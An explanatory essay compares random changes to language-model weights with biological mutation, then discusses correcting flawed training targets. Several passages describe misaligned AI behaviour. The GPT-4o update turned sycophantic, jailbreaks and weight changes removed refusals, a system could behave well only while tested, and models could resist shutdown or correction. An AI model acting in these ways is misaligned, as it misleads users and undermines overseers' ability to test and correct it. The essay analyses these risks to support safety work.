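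### The same weights before and after tuning

Experiments on weights allow a more direct comparison with mutation, because researchers can add random noise to a trained model and see whether it gets better or worse. Some use evolution strategies, a training method that repeatedly makes noisy copies of a model, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use the method successfully to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters.

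Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, used evolution strategies to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four-by-four Sudoku and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Each of the 500 rounds used 30 noisy copies of the model and the same 800 problems. The team also saved the model every 100 rounds and tested 300 random changes to its weights at each of nine sizes.

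Before training, random changes had little effect on the average score, though larger changes made the scores vary more. After 100 rounds of training, the average score fell as the changes got larger. After 500 rounds it fell more steeply, and in Sudoku, changes of the size used in training left the scores several standard deviations below the unchanged model's. Small changes still occasionally helped. Fisher's model predicts that random changes are more likely to harm when they are larger and when the system is closer to its optimum.

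The average effect doesn't fit the quadratic version of Fisher's model, which predicts the same average damage at every distance. Here the average change did almost no damage to the untrained model but a great deal after training. The more general rule based on curvature still works, and Dailey and colleagues use it in their analysis. Under that rule, the untrained model's upward and downward curvatures must have roughly cancelled, and training moved the model to a place where the score curves down much more strongly. Ardell and colleagues found a similar trend in yeast, where the average mutation was worse in strains that grew faster.

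The network has far more weights than dimensions that matter. In the team's mathematical model, the average noisy copy can't fall more than √(m/2) standard deviations below the original, where m is roughly the number of directions in which the score curves. A gap of three standard deviations therefore requires an m of at least 18, whereas the network has seven billion weights. The team also estimates that each training step moves the network about 15,000 times further in irrelevant directions than in the useful one, with little effect on performance. In Fisher's original model, all of that sideways movement would do harm.

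For nearly all of the training, every noisy copy was worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. A random change can be too large to help even when a smaller change in the same direction would. Random changes in so many dimensions are nearly all the same size, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. Averaging the changes, with more weight on the better ones, keeps the useful movement and cancels much of the rest.

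With smaller noise, more copies beat the original, but training was slower because the differences between copies were harder to distinguish from chance. The share of changes that help is therefore a poor measure of how much a training process can learn from them. Dailey and colleagues found the same pattern in a second language model and in a small image classifier with 60,000 weights.

### Random improvements near pretrained weights

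Random changes to a model's weights can often help before the model is tuned for a particular task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 random versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models of different sizes by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights. The table gives the share of versions that matched or beat the original. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems.

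| Task | Model with 0.5 billion weights | Model with 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

In Fisher's model, random changes can't help more than half the time. Most changes to the largest model did no measurable harm to its performance on the task, but these shares include versions that only matched the original, so they don't show that most changes improved it.

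The randomly changed versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others. Pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of text, so its weights may be near the best compromise across tasks without being the best for any single one. Bostrom and Sandberg made a similar point about the human body. A random change may help with arithmetic because nobody had yet tuned the weights specifically for arithmetic.

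Gan and Isola tested this idea in a much simpler network that learned to continue curves such as straight lines and waves. They made 1,000 random changes and checked whether any of the changed networks continued a straight line better than the original. If the network had no training, small changes made almost no difference. If it had trained on many kinds of curve, some of the changed networks continued the line much better. If it had trained only on straight lines, it was already close to perfect, and random changes didn't improve it.

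Random changes probably helped the large language models more often than the small ones because the same amount of noise is effectively a bigger step for a small model, which has less redundancy to absorb it. Otherwise, under Fisher's model, random changes should help the large models less often, because they are better at the tasks. In follow-up experiments, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful amount of noise in a model's last layer tended to increase with model size (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*). The zero for the smallest model may therefore mean that the step was too large, not that no helpful changes existed nearby.

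Gan and Isola also suggest that their result helps to explain why training on random rewards can improve accuracy. If most directions lead to higher accuracy on a task, a reward that pushes the model in an arbitrary direction will often make the model more accurate.

### How much of the improvement is real

Gan and Isola turned their result into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 practice problems, and combines their answers by vote. The method often matched standard reinforcement learning. But because it selects the best copies and combines their answers, its success shows little about what one random change does.

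Part of the gain is also superficial. A 3-billion-weight model reached 86.7% on GSM8K with this method. Gan and Isola attribute 19.0 points of that score to problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points to problems it had got wrong.

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains, then showed that they don't require any change to the weights. They gave each possible word or word fragment a fixed random bonus or penalty instead of adding noise to the model, then selected the best sets of bonuses and penalties and took a vote as before. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 66.6% to 90.7%, compared with 90.8% from changing its weights. Variety, selection and voting were enough to explain the improvement, without any specially skilled models among the random versions.

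Their data on individual versions are more useful for judging random changes. On 200 new Countdown problems, the original model scored 67.7%, versions chosen at random averaged about 69.4%, and the versions that had done best on the practice problems averaged 69.7%. The best single version beat the original by 11 points on the practice problems but by only 2.4 on the new ones.

The average random change may therefore have helped slightly, which would contradict the asymmetry claim about expected value, but the gain was only three or four problems out of 200. Another test changed just one internal component of the model at a time. For most of the components tested, 92–98% of random versions beat the original on the practice problems. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the versions were all compared with the same score. If the original happened to do badly on those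 200 problems, almost any change would seem to help.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, measured how much luck contributes. For each of several Qwen2.5 models, they picked the version that scored highest on the practice problems out of 1,000 random versions, then tested it on new problems. The table shows that version's gain over the original model, in percentage points.

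| Task | Weights (billions) | Gain on practice problems | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Countdown | 1.5 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| Countdown | 3 | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500 | 1.5 | 5.3 | −1.2 |

Some of the improvements are real, especially on tasks where the original model was weak. On MATH-500, however, the model that had seemed best was slightly worse than the original. A more sophisticated search found higher practice scores, but its result was also worse than the original. The team concludes that a search can raise the practice score by exploiting noise in it, even when no better model exists nearby.

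Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, ran a similar test on 18 models. They made 300 randomly altered versions of each, kept the 20 that did best on one set of GSM8K problems, and retested them on another. On average, a fifth of the 20 still beat the original, and for six of the models none did. Since the 20 were chosen for doing well, the share among all 300 was probably lower still. Gan and Isola report a much higher share, 64%, but their figure comes from a larger model and counts ties.

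*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compared random changes to a language model's weights with the ordinary randomness in how the model chooses its words. On two open-ended mathematics problems, changing the weights produced some useful variety, but ordinary sampling from the unchanged model found better solutions. Together, these studies suggest that moderate random changes to a large pretrained model often do little harm on a given task and occasionally help. They give little support to the idea that such changes usually improve the model.

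### Refusals and other behaviour

A few experiments measure something closer to values than puzzle scores are. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether four open chatbots would still refuse harmful requests after random changes to their weights. They chose random directions, scaled them to the size of each layer's weights, and moved the models by up to half that amount. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

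Peng and colleagues found that small changes to a model's weights had almost no effect on its refusals. Beyond a certain distance from the original weights, which varied between models, refusals collapsed almost all at once. They call the safe region a "safety basin". General ability was highest in the unchanged model and declined gradually as the changes grew. The refusals resemble a protein with stability to spare, which can absorb some damage before it suddenly fails.

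The test couldn't have found many improvements, because the original models already refused almost everything. On a longer list of 520 requests, they failed to refuse only 0.19% to 2.5%. The experiment fits the prediction that changes to a well-tuned system can do little except harm, but refusal rates this close to 100% would give that result however well or badly the models were tuned in other ways.

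The team reported that the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing. A random change can therefore remove a safeguard while leaving much of a system's competence intact, which is more worrying than general damage. The evidence is limited, because the test looked for typical refusal phrases and counted any other reply as a failure. Refusing harmful requests is also only one behaviour, and a model could continue to refuse them while pursuing bad goals.

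Slight random changes to a model's weights did improve safety in one respect, by making existing jailbreaks much less successful. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Attackers had tuned these prompts to be nearly optimal for the original weights, so a change in almost any direction harmed the attack rather than the model. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on many altered versions of the model.

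Directed changes are much more dangerous than random ones. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on just ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chatbot stop refusing harmful requests. *AsFT* (2025) found that the safety basin is uneven. A model's weights can move far along the line between their values before and after safety training without making the model unsafe, but only a short way in directions associated with harmful training. Tests with random noise can easily miss a narrow side of the basin, because a random direction in billions of dimensions almost never points towards it.

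Gröger and colleagues found a similar difference in more varied behaviours, including answering in a given language, adopting a persona and applying a simple rule. For each behaviour, they trained a small, constant adjustment to a model's internal activity that produced it, then changed the adjustment's direction. The adjustment typically kept at least 90% of its effect when they rotated it by up to 34 degrees. For language, persona and format, the limit was only 13 degrees when they rotated it towards an adjustment that produced a different behaviour of this kind.

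They also searched for these behaviours by changing weights at random, but usually failed. The search found a version with a lasting improvement only 17% of the time in the quarter of cases where the behaviour tolerated the most variation in its adjustment, and never in the quarter where it tolerated the least. Therefore, although random changes can leave a model's arithmetic intact or even improve it, they are much less likely to give it a particular new disposition.

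## How harmful changes are removed, and what follows for training targets

Most mutations are harmful, but natural selection removes the harmful ones about as fast as new ones appear, so organisms don't steadily decay. AI developers also use testing, monitoring and retraining to filter out harmful changes. The damage an imperfect training target does depends partly on which errors these methods catch.

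### Mutation–selection balance

The simplest case is an organism with one copy of each gene. Mutation turns the normal version of a gene into a harmful one at a rate of μ per generation, and carriers of the harmful version leave a fraction s fewer offspring. Let q be the share of the population that carries it. While q is small, mutation adds about μ to it each generation and selection removes about sq. The two cancel when

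q = μ/s.

The carriers then lower the population's average fitness by q × s, which equals μ.

If μ is one in a million and the mutation reduces its carriers' fitness by 1%, about one individual in 10,000 carries it. If it reduces their fitness by 10%, only one in 100,000 does. The population loses a millionth of its fitness either way, because a mutation that is ten times as harmful has a tenth as many carriers. In the long run, this loss depends on how often the mutation arises, not on how much harm it does. According to *Mutation load under additive fitness effects*, the approximation is very accurate as long as s is much larger than the mutation rate.

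These small harms add up over a whole genome. In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) calculate that if 5% of the genome matters to fitness and each harmful mutation has an s of 1%, the average person carries about 320 harmful mutations. Someone with none would be about five times as fit as the average person, but the chance of being born that way is about e⁻³²⁰, so no such person will ever exist. The fittest person likely to exist in a population of a billion would be only 1.56 times as fit as average. Selection keeps the number of harmful mutations stable at a level well above zero.

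### When selection is too weak

Chance outweighs selection when a mutation reduces fitness by less than about 1/Ne, the inverse of the effective population size, so selection removes harmful mutations less effectively in small populations. If these populations are asexual, the mutations can build up through a process called Muller's ratchet. Suppose offspring acquire an average of 0.1 harmful mutations each, and each mutation reduces fitness by 2%. In a very large population, the share of individuals with no harmful mutations settles at e^(−0.1/0.02), or about 0.7%. That is roughly 6,700 individuals in a population of a million, but only seven in a population of 1,000.

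Those seven could easily die out by bad luck. The best remaining individuals then have one harmful mutation each, and when they die out too, the best have two. Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet*, explain that each loss, or "click", is permanent if mutations almost never reverse. Sexual reproduction can undo the damage by combining the undamaged parts of two genomes. Some bacteria can also acquire genes from one another. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* cites an experiment in which *Salmonella* that had no chance to do so accumulated harmful mutations, and some lost the ability to make amino acids they needed.

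In the virus experiment by Silander and colleagues, the smallest populations with a well-adapted ancestor all lost fitness. But five of six larger populations, in which 30 or 100 colonies started each round, ended up fitter than the same ancestor.

Weak selection may also explain why organisms don't copy their DNA more accurately. A gene variant that causes a few extra mutations does slight harm on average, which may be too little for selection to remove it from a small population. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates per generation are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled relatives of animals and plants, which have huge populations, than in vertebrates. It is less clear whether the theory explains the differences among mammals.

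### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson believes that weak selection is now harming human cultures, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines his reasoning. Competition between species does more to keep them well adapted than evolution within each species, and the same is true of cultures. In the last few centuries the number of distinct cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war have become less common. Norms keep changing within the few large cultures that remain, but there is less competition between cultures to weed out harmful changes.

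In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that this should worry even people who don't care about survival for its own sake, because a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else. He thinks a solution would require either restoring strong natural selection of cultures or replacing it, and that both would be hard and require sacrifices.

One reply, in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, is to ask from whose perspective drift is a problem. A reader commenting on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether people would be better off today if culture had frozen in 1500. Most people alive then would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land.

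The reply shows that changes earlier generations would have hated can be improvements. But it relies on modern values to evaluate the changes, and the changes helped to produce those values, so almost any drift would look good by that test. Hanson's standard, survival, avoids this circularity, but a culture can survive for a long time without being good. Filters on AI systems have the same problem, because what passes them may not be what people would endorse.

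### What removes errors from an AI system

Developers test a model before release, monitor it in use, retrain it when they find faults, and sometimes withdraw it. In natural selection, a harmful mutation becomes rarer because of the harm it does, so worse mutations disappear faster. By contrast, the harm done by an error in an AI system may have little to do with how easily developers notice it.

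Suppose each update to a model introduces m new flaws, developers fix a share d of the existing flaws before the next update, and each flaw does an amount of harm h. The number of flaws settles at m/d, and the total harm at mh/d. In the genetic formula for mutation–selection balance, s is both h and d, so it cancels out. In AI, h and d are separate quantities, so they don't cancel. If each update brings two new flaws and developers fix half of all flaws each time, about four remain. If the flaws are just as harmful but so subtle that developers fix only 1% of them each time, about 200 remain, and the total harm is 50 times as large.

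Chance affects these checks too, because tests are finite. Suppose a model gives bad advice on 2% of test questions and an update raises this to 3%. With 1,000 questions for each version, the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so developers could easily attribute it to chance. Twenty updates that each added one percentage point would raise the rate to 22%, even though no single comparison looked alarming. This resembles Muller's ratchet. Unlike a population of bacteria, though, developers can compare the latest model with a much older one, which would reveal the decline at once, and they can restore a saved copy.

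### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made it sycophantic, meaning too flattering or agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which measure things like whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

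Other parts of the update concerned memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, flattery changes the total score by

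0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1,

so training still discourages it. Now suppose another change lets the model remember more about each user, which makes its flattery more pleasing and raises the advantage on user ratings from 2 points to 2.5. Without the new signal, this would have no effect on training, because user ratings would have no weight. With it, the total becomes +0.05, and training starts to reward flattery. The memory change is like a conditionally neutral mutation, which does no harm until another mutation appears.

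The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called that decision wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

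The episode shows that a well-meant change to a reward can make a model worse, and that a developer who monitors the model can withdraw such a change within days. It is poor evidence about random changes, because OpenAI chose this one for its expected benefits and the resulting error was biased towards what users enjoy. One failure also cannot show how often updates do harm.

### Errors that tests miss

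OpenAI's trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. If flattery earns good ratings, it raises both the reward in training and the score in the trial. More users would have made that score more precise but wouldn't have corrected this bias. The expert testers were useful because their judgement didn't depend on those ratings.

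A short test can also miss harm that develops slowly. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret a decision based on it a year later. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Other errors are too rare for testing to find reliably. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. If 500 million people then have one conversation each per week, the fault will occur about 500 times a week. The narrow spikes that Cross and colleagues describe are an extreme case, since a test can miss them almost entirely while a strong optimiser moves towards them. A system could also pass any number of tests by recognising them and behaving well only while being tested.

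Developers can correct many of these errors after release if the first failure leaves them able to. Similarly, natural selection removes a lethal mutation when its carrier dies and the rest of the population survives, but it could not remove a mutation whose first carrier killed everyone. If each release of a very powerful AI had a 1% chance of causing irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 releases would be about 39%, even if developers quickly fixed every other fault.

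A system might also resist correction. Cross and colleagues warn that a system maximising a flawed objective could try to stop people from changing it, since a changed system would probably score worse by the current objective. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### Which terms to include, and how to change them

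Leaving a value out of a training target can do much more damage than giving it the wrong weight, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes suggests. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, a target that gives beauty a fifth of its proper weight loses 0.85 units of true utility, while one that ignores beauty loses 2.40. Developers should therefore try to include everything important before they refine the weights.

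The strongest objection is that developers often leave a value out because they can't measure it, and a poor measure can make the target worse. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, for example, was itself an extra term. Writing the right value down isn't enough either. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, yet Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the released model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A value also has to influence the rewards and the release tests. OpenAI similarly said that it needed strong tests to back up its stated goals, and it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

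Making small changes and testing each before the next should also be safer than making large ones. In Fisher's model, suppose an objective has 100 traits and is at a distance of 1 from the optimum, and developers try random changes but keep only those that help. One change of length 0.2 lowers the squared distance by 0.003 on average. Ten changes of length 0.02, tested one at a time, lower it by about 0.014.

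This assumes perfect tests, and small changes are harder to test. Their effects here are typically a tenth as large, so developers would need about 100 times as many test cases to detect them equally well. Some effects can be too small to distinguish from noise, which is the drift barrier again. Testing changes separately can also miss harmful combinations. OpenAI tested many minor adjustments to GPT-4o independently and then evaluated the combined model, but it missed the model's sycophancy because it wasn't testing for it. Small steps are most useful when developers test the combined result for many kinds of harm and compare it with much older versions.

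### Limiting optimisation

A system can also be safer if it doesn't search for the highest score. Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

In the clinic example, 30% of treatment plans work. A maximiser always picks from the 1% that look excellent on paper but are useless. If q is 10%, the quantilizer picks from a group in which one plan in ten is useless and the other nine work.

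| How the system chooses | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 30% |
| Quantilizer, q = 50% | 60% |
| Quantilizer, q = 30% | 97% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 90% |
| Quantilizer, q = 2% | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 0% |
| Maximiser | 0% |

The method also limits the risk from errors nobody has noticed. Picking at random from the top fraction q of plans makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as picking at random from all of them. If one plan in a million would kill the patient, a quantilizer with a q of 10% chooses such a plan at most once in 100,000 picks, even if the objective gives it the highest score.

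Making a system safer in this way would also lower its performance. If the scores are accurate and true utility follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the top 10% of options average about 1.8, while the best of 1,000 averages about 3.2. A company whose rivals use maximisers might find that difference hard to accept. The right q also depends on how common the bad options are, which developers may not know. In the clinic, reducing q from 10% to 1% takes the success rate from 90% to zero. Small risks also add up over many choices. A system that makes 100,000 choices, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

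Quantilizers do little about bad options that are common. Chatbots can easily produce flattering answers, so if the reward favours flattery, many of the top 10% of answers might be flattering. The changes OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o episode concern feedback, testing and users' control over the model's behaviour, not how strongly training optimises the reward.

### Revising the target over time

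Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising an incomplete proxy as circumstances change. At each revision, people estimate how much true utility they would gain by putting slightly more resources into each attribute. The new proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest gains, and the system holds all other attributes constant.

Their content recommender, which starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, illustrates the scheme. Extra revenue initially takes little attention, while a small cut in diversity frees a lot, so the first proxy might cover revenue and diversity. With the other two attributes fixed, the system does best with 5 of each, which raises true utility from 16 to 18. The next proxy covers engagement and well-being, which also end at 5 each. This raises true utility to 20, the highest possible, although each proxy included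 only two of the four values. A fixed proxy that counted only revenue and engagement would have ended with a true utility of about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, the scheme reaches the best attainable state. If the system can't hold the other attributes constant, a related scheme still guarantees some improvement, as long as the system reduces an attribute only to free resources for attributes in the proxy and changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time. Without any such limits, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

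Neth objects that the scheme requires measurements people don't have, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. People would have to know how much each attribute contributes to true utility in every situation, including attributes they can't measure. The system would also have to hold those attributes constant. This is a serious objection to the guarantee, though Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm.

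Neth's less demanding alternative, "chill optimization", requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They let the system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things get worse, and try to build a better proxy. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o update in much the same way. The company didn't need to know the ideal weight for user ratings to see that the new model was worse than the old one, and it then planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

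But the trial before release had indicated the wrong direction of change, so even the direction can be hard to judge. Neth adds that harm may appear only after a delay, and that other factors may hide it or cause a decline themselves. Stopping when things get worse also doesn't guarantee any improvement, since the first proxy might do harm from the start.

### Keeping the system correctable

Revising a target, restoring an old model and stopping a harmful system all require the system to accept correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their scheme works only if the system doesn't interfere when people adjust its proxy. Keeping a system correctable deserves priority over most refinements to its target, because it lets developers fix mistakes they discover later.

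Developers also have to train a system to accept correction, and that training is subject to the same errors as the rest. A system might accept shutdown in every test but resist it when the stakes are higher. A correctable system also depends on the people who correct it, who may misjudge what went wrong or have bad aims.

Neth nevertheless thinks that getting AI systems to let people switch them off is probably easier than building the best proxy for every situation. Developers can describe the desired behaviour in a sentence and check whether a system complied, whereas they can't list everything people value or measure how much of it an outcome contains.
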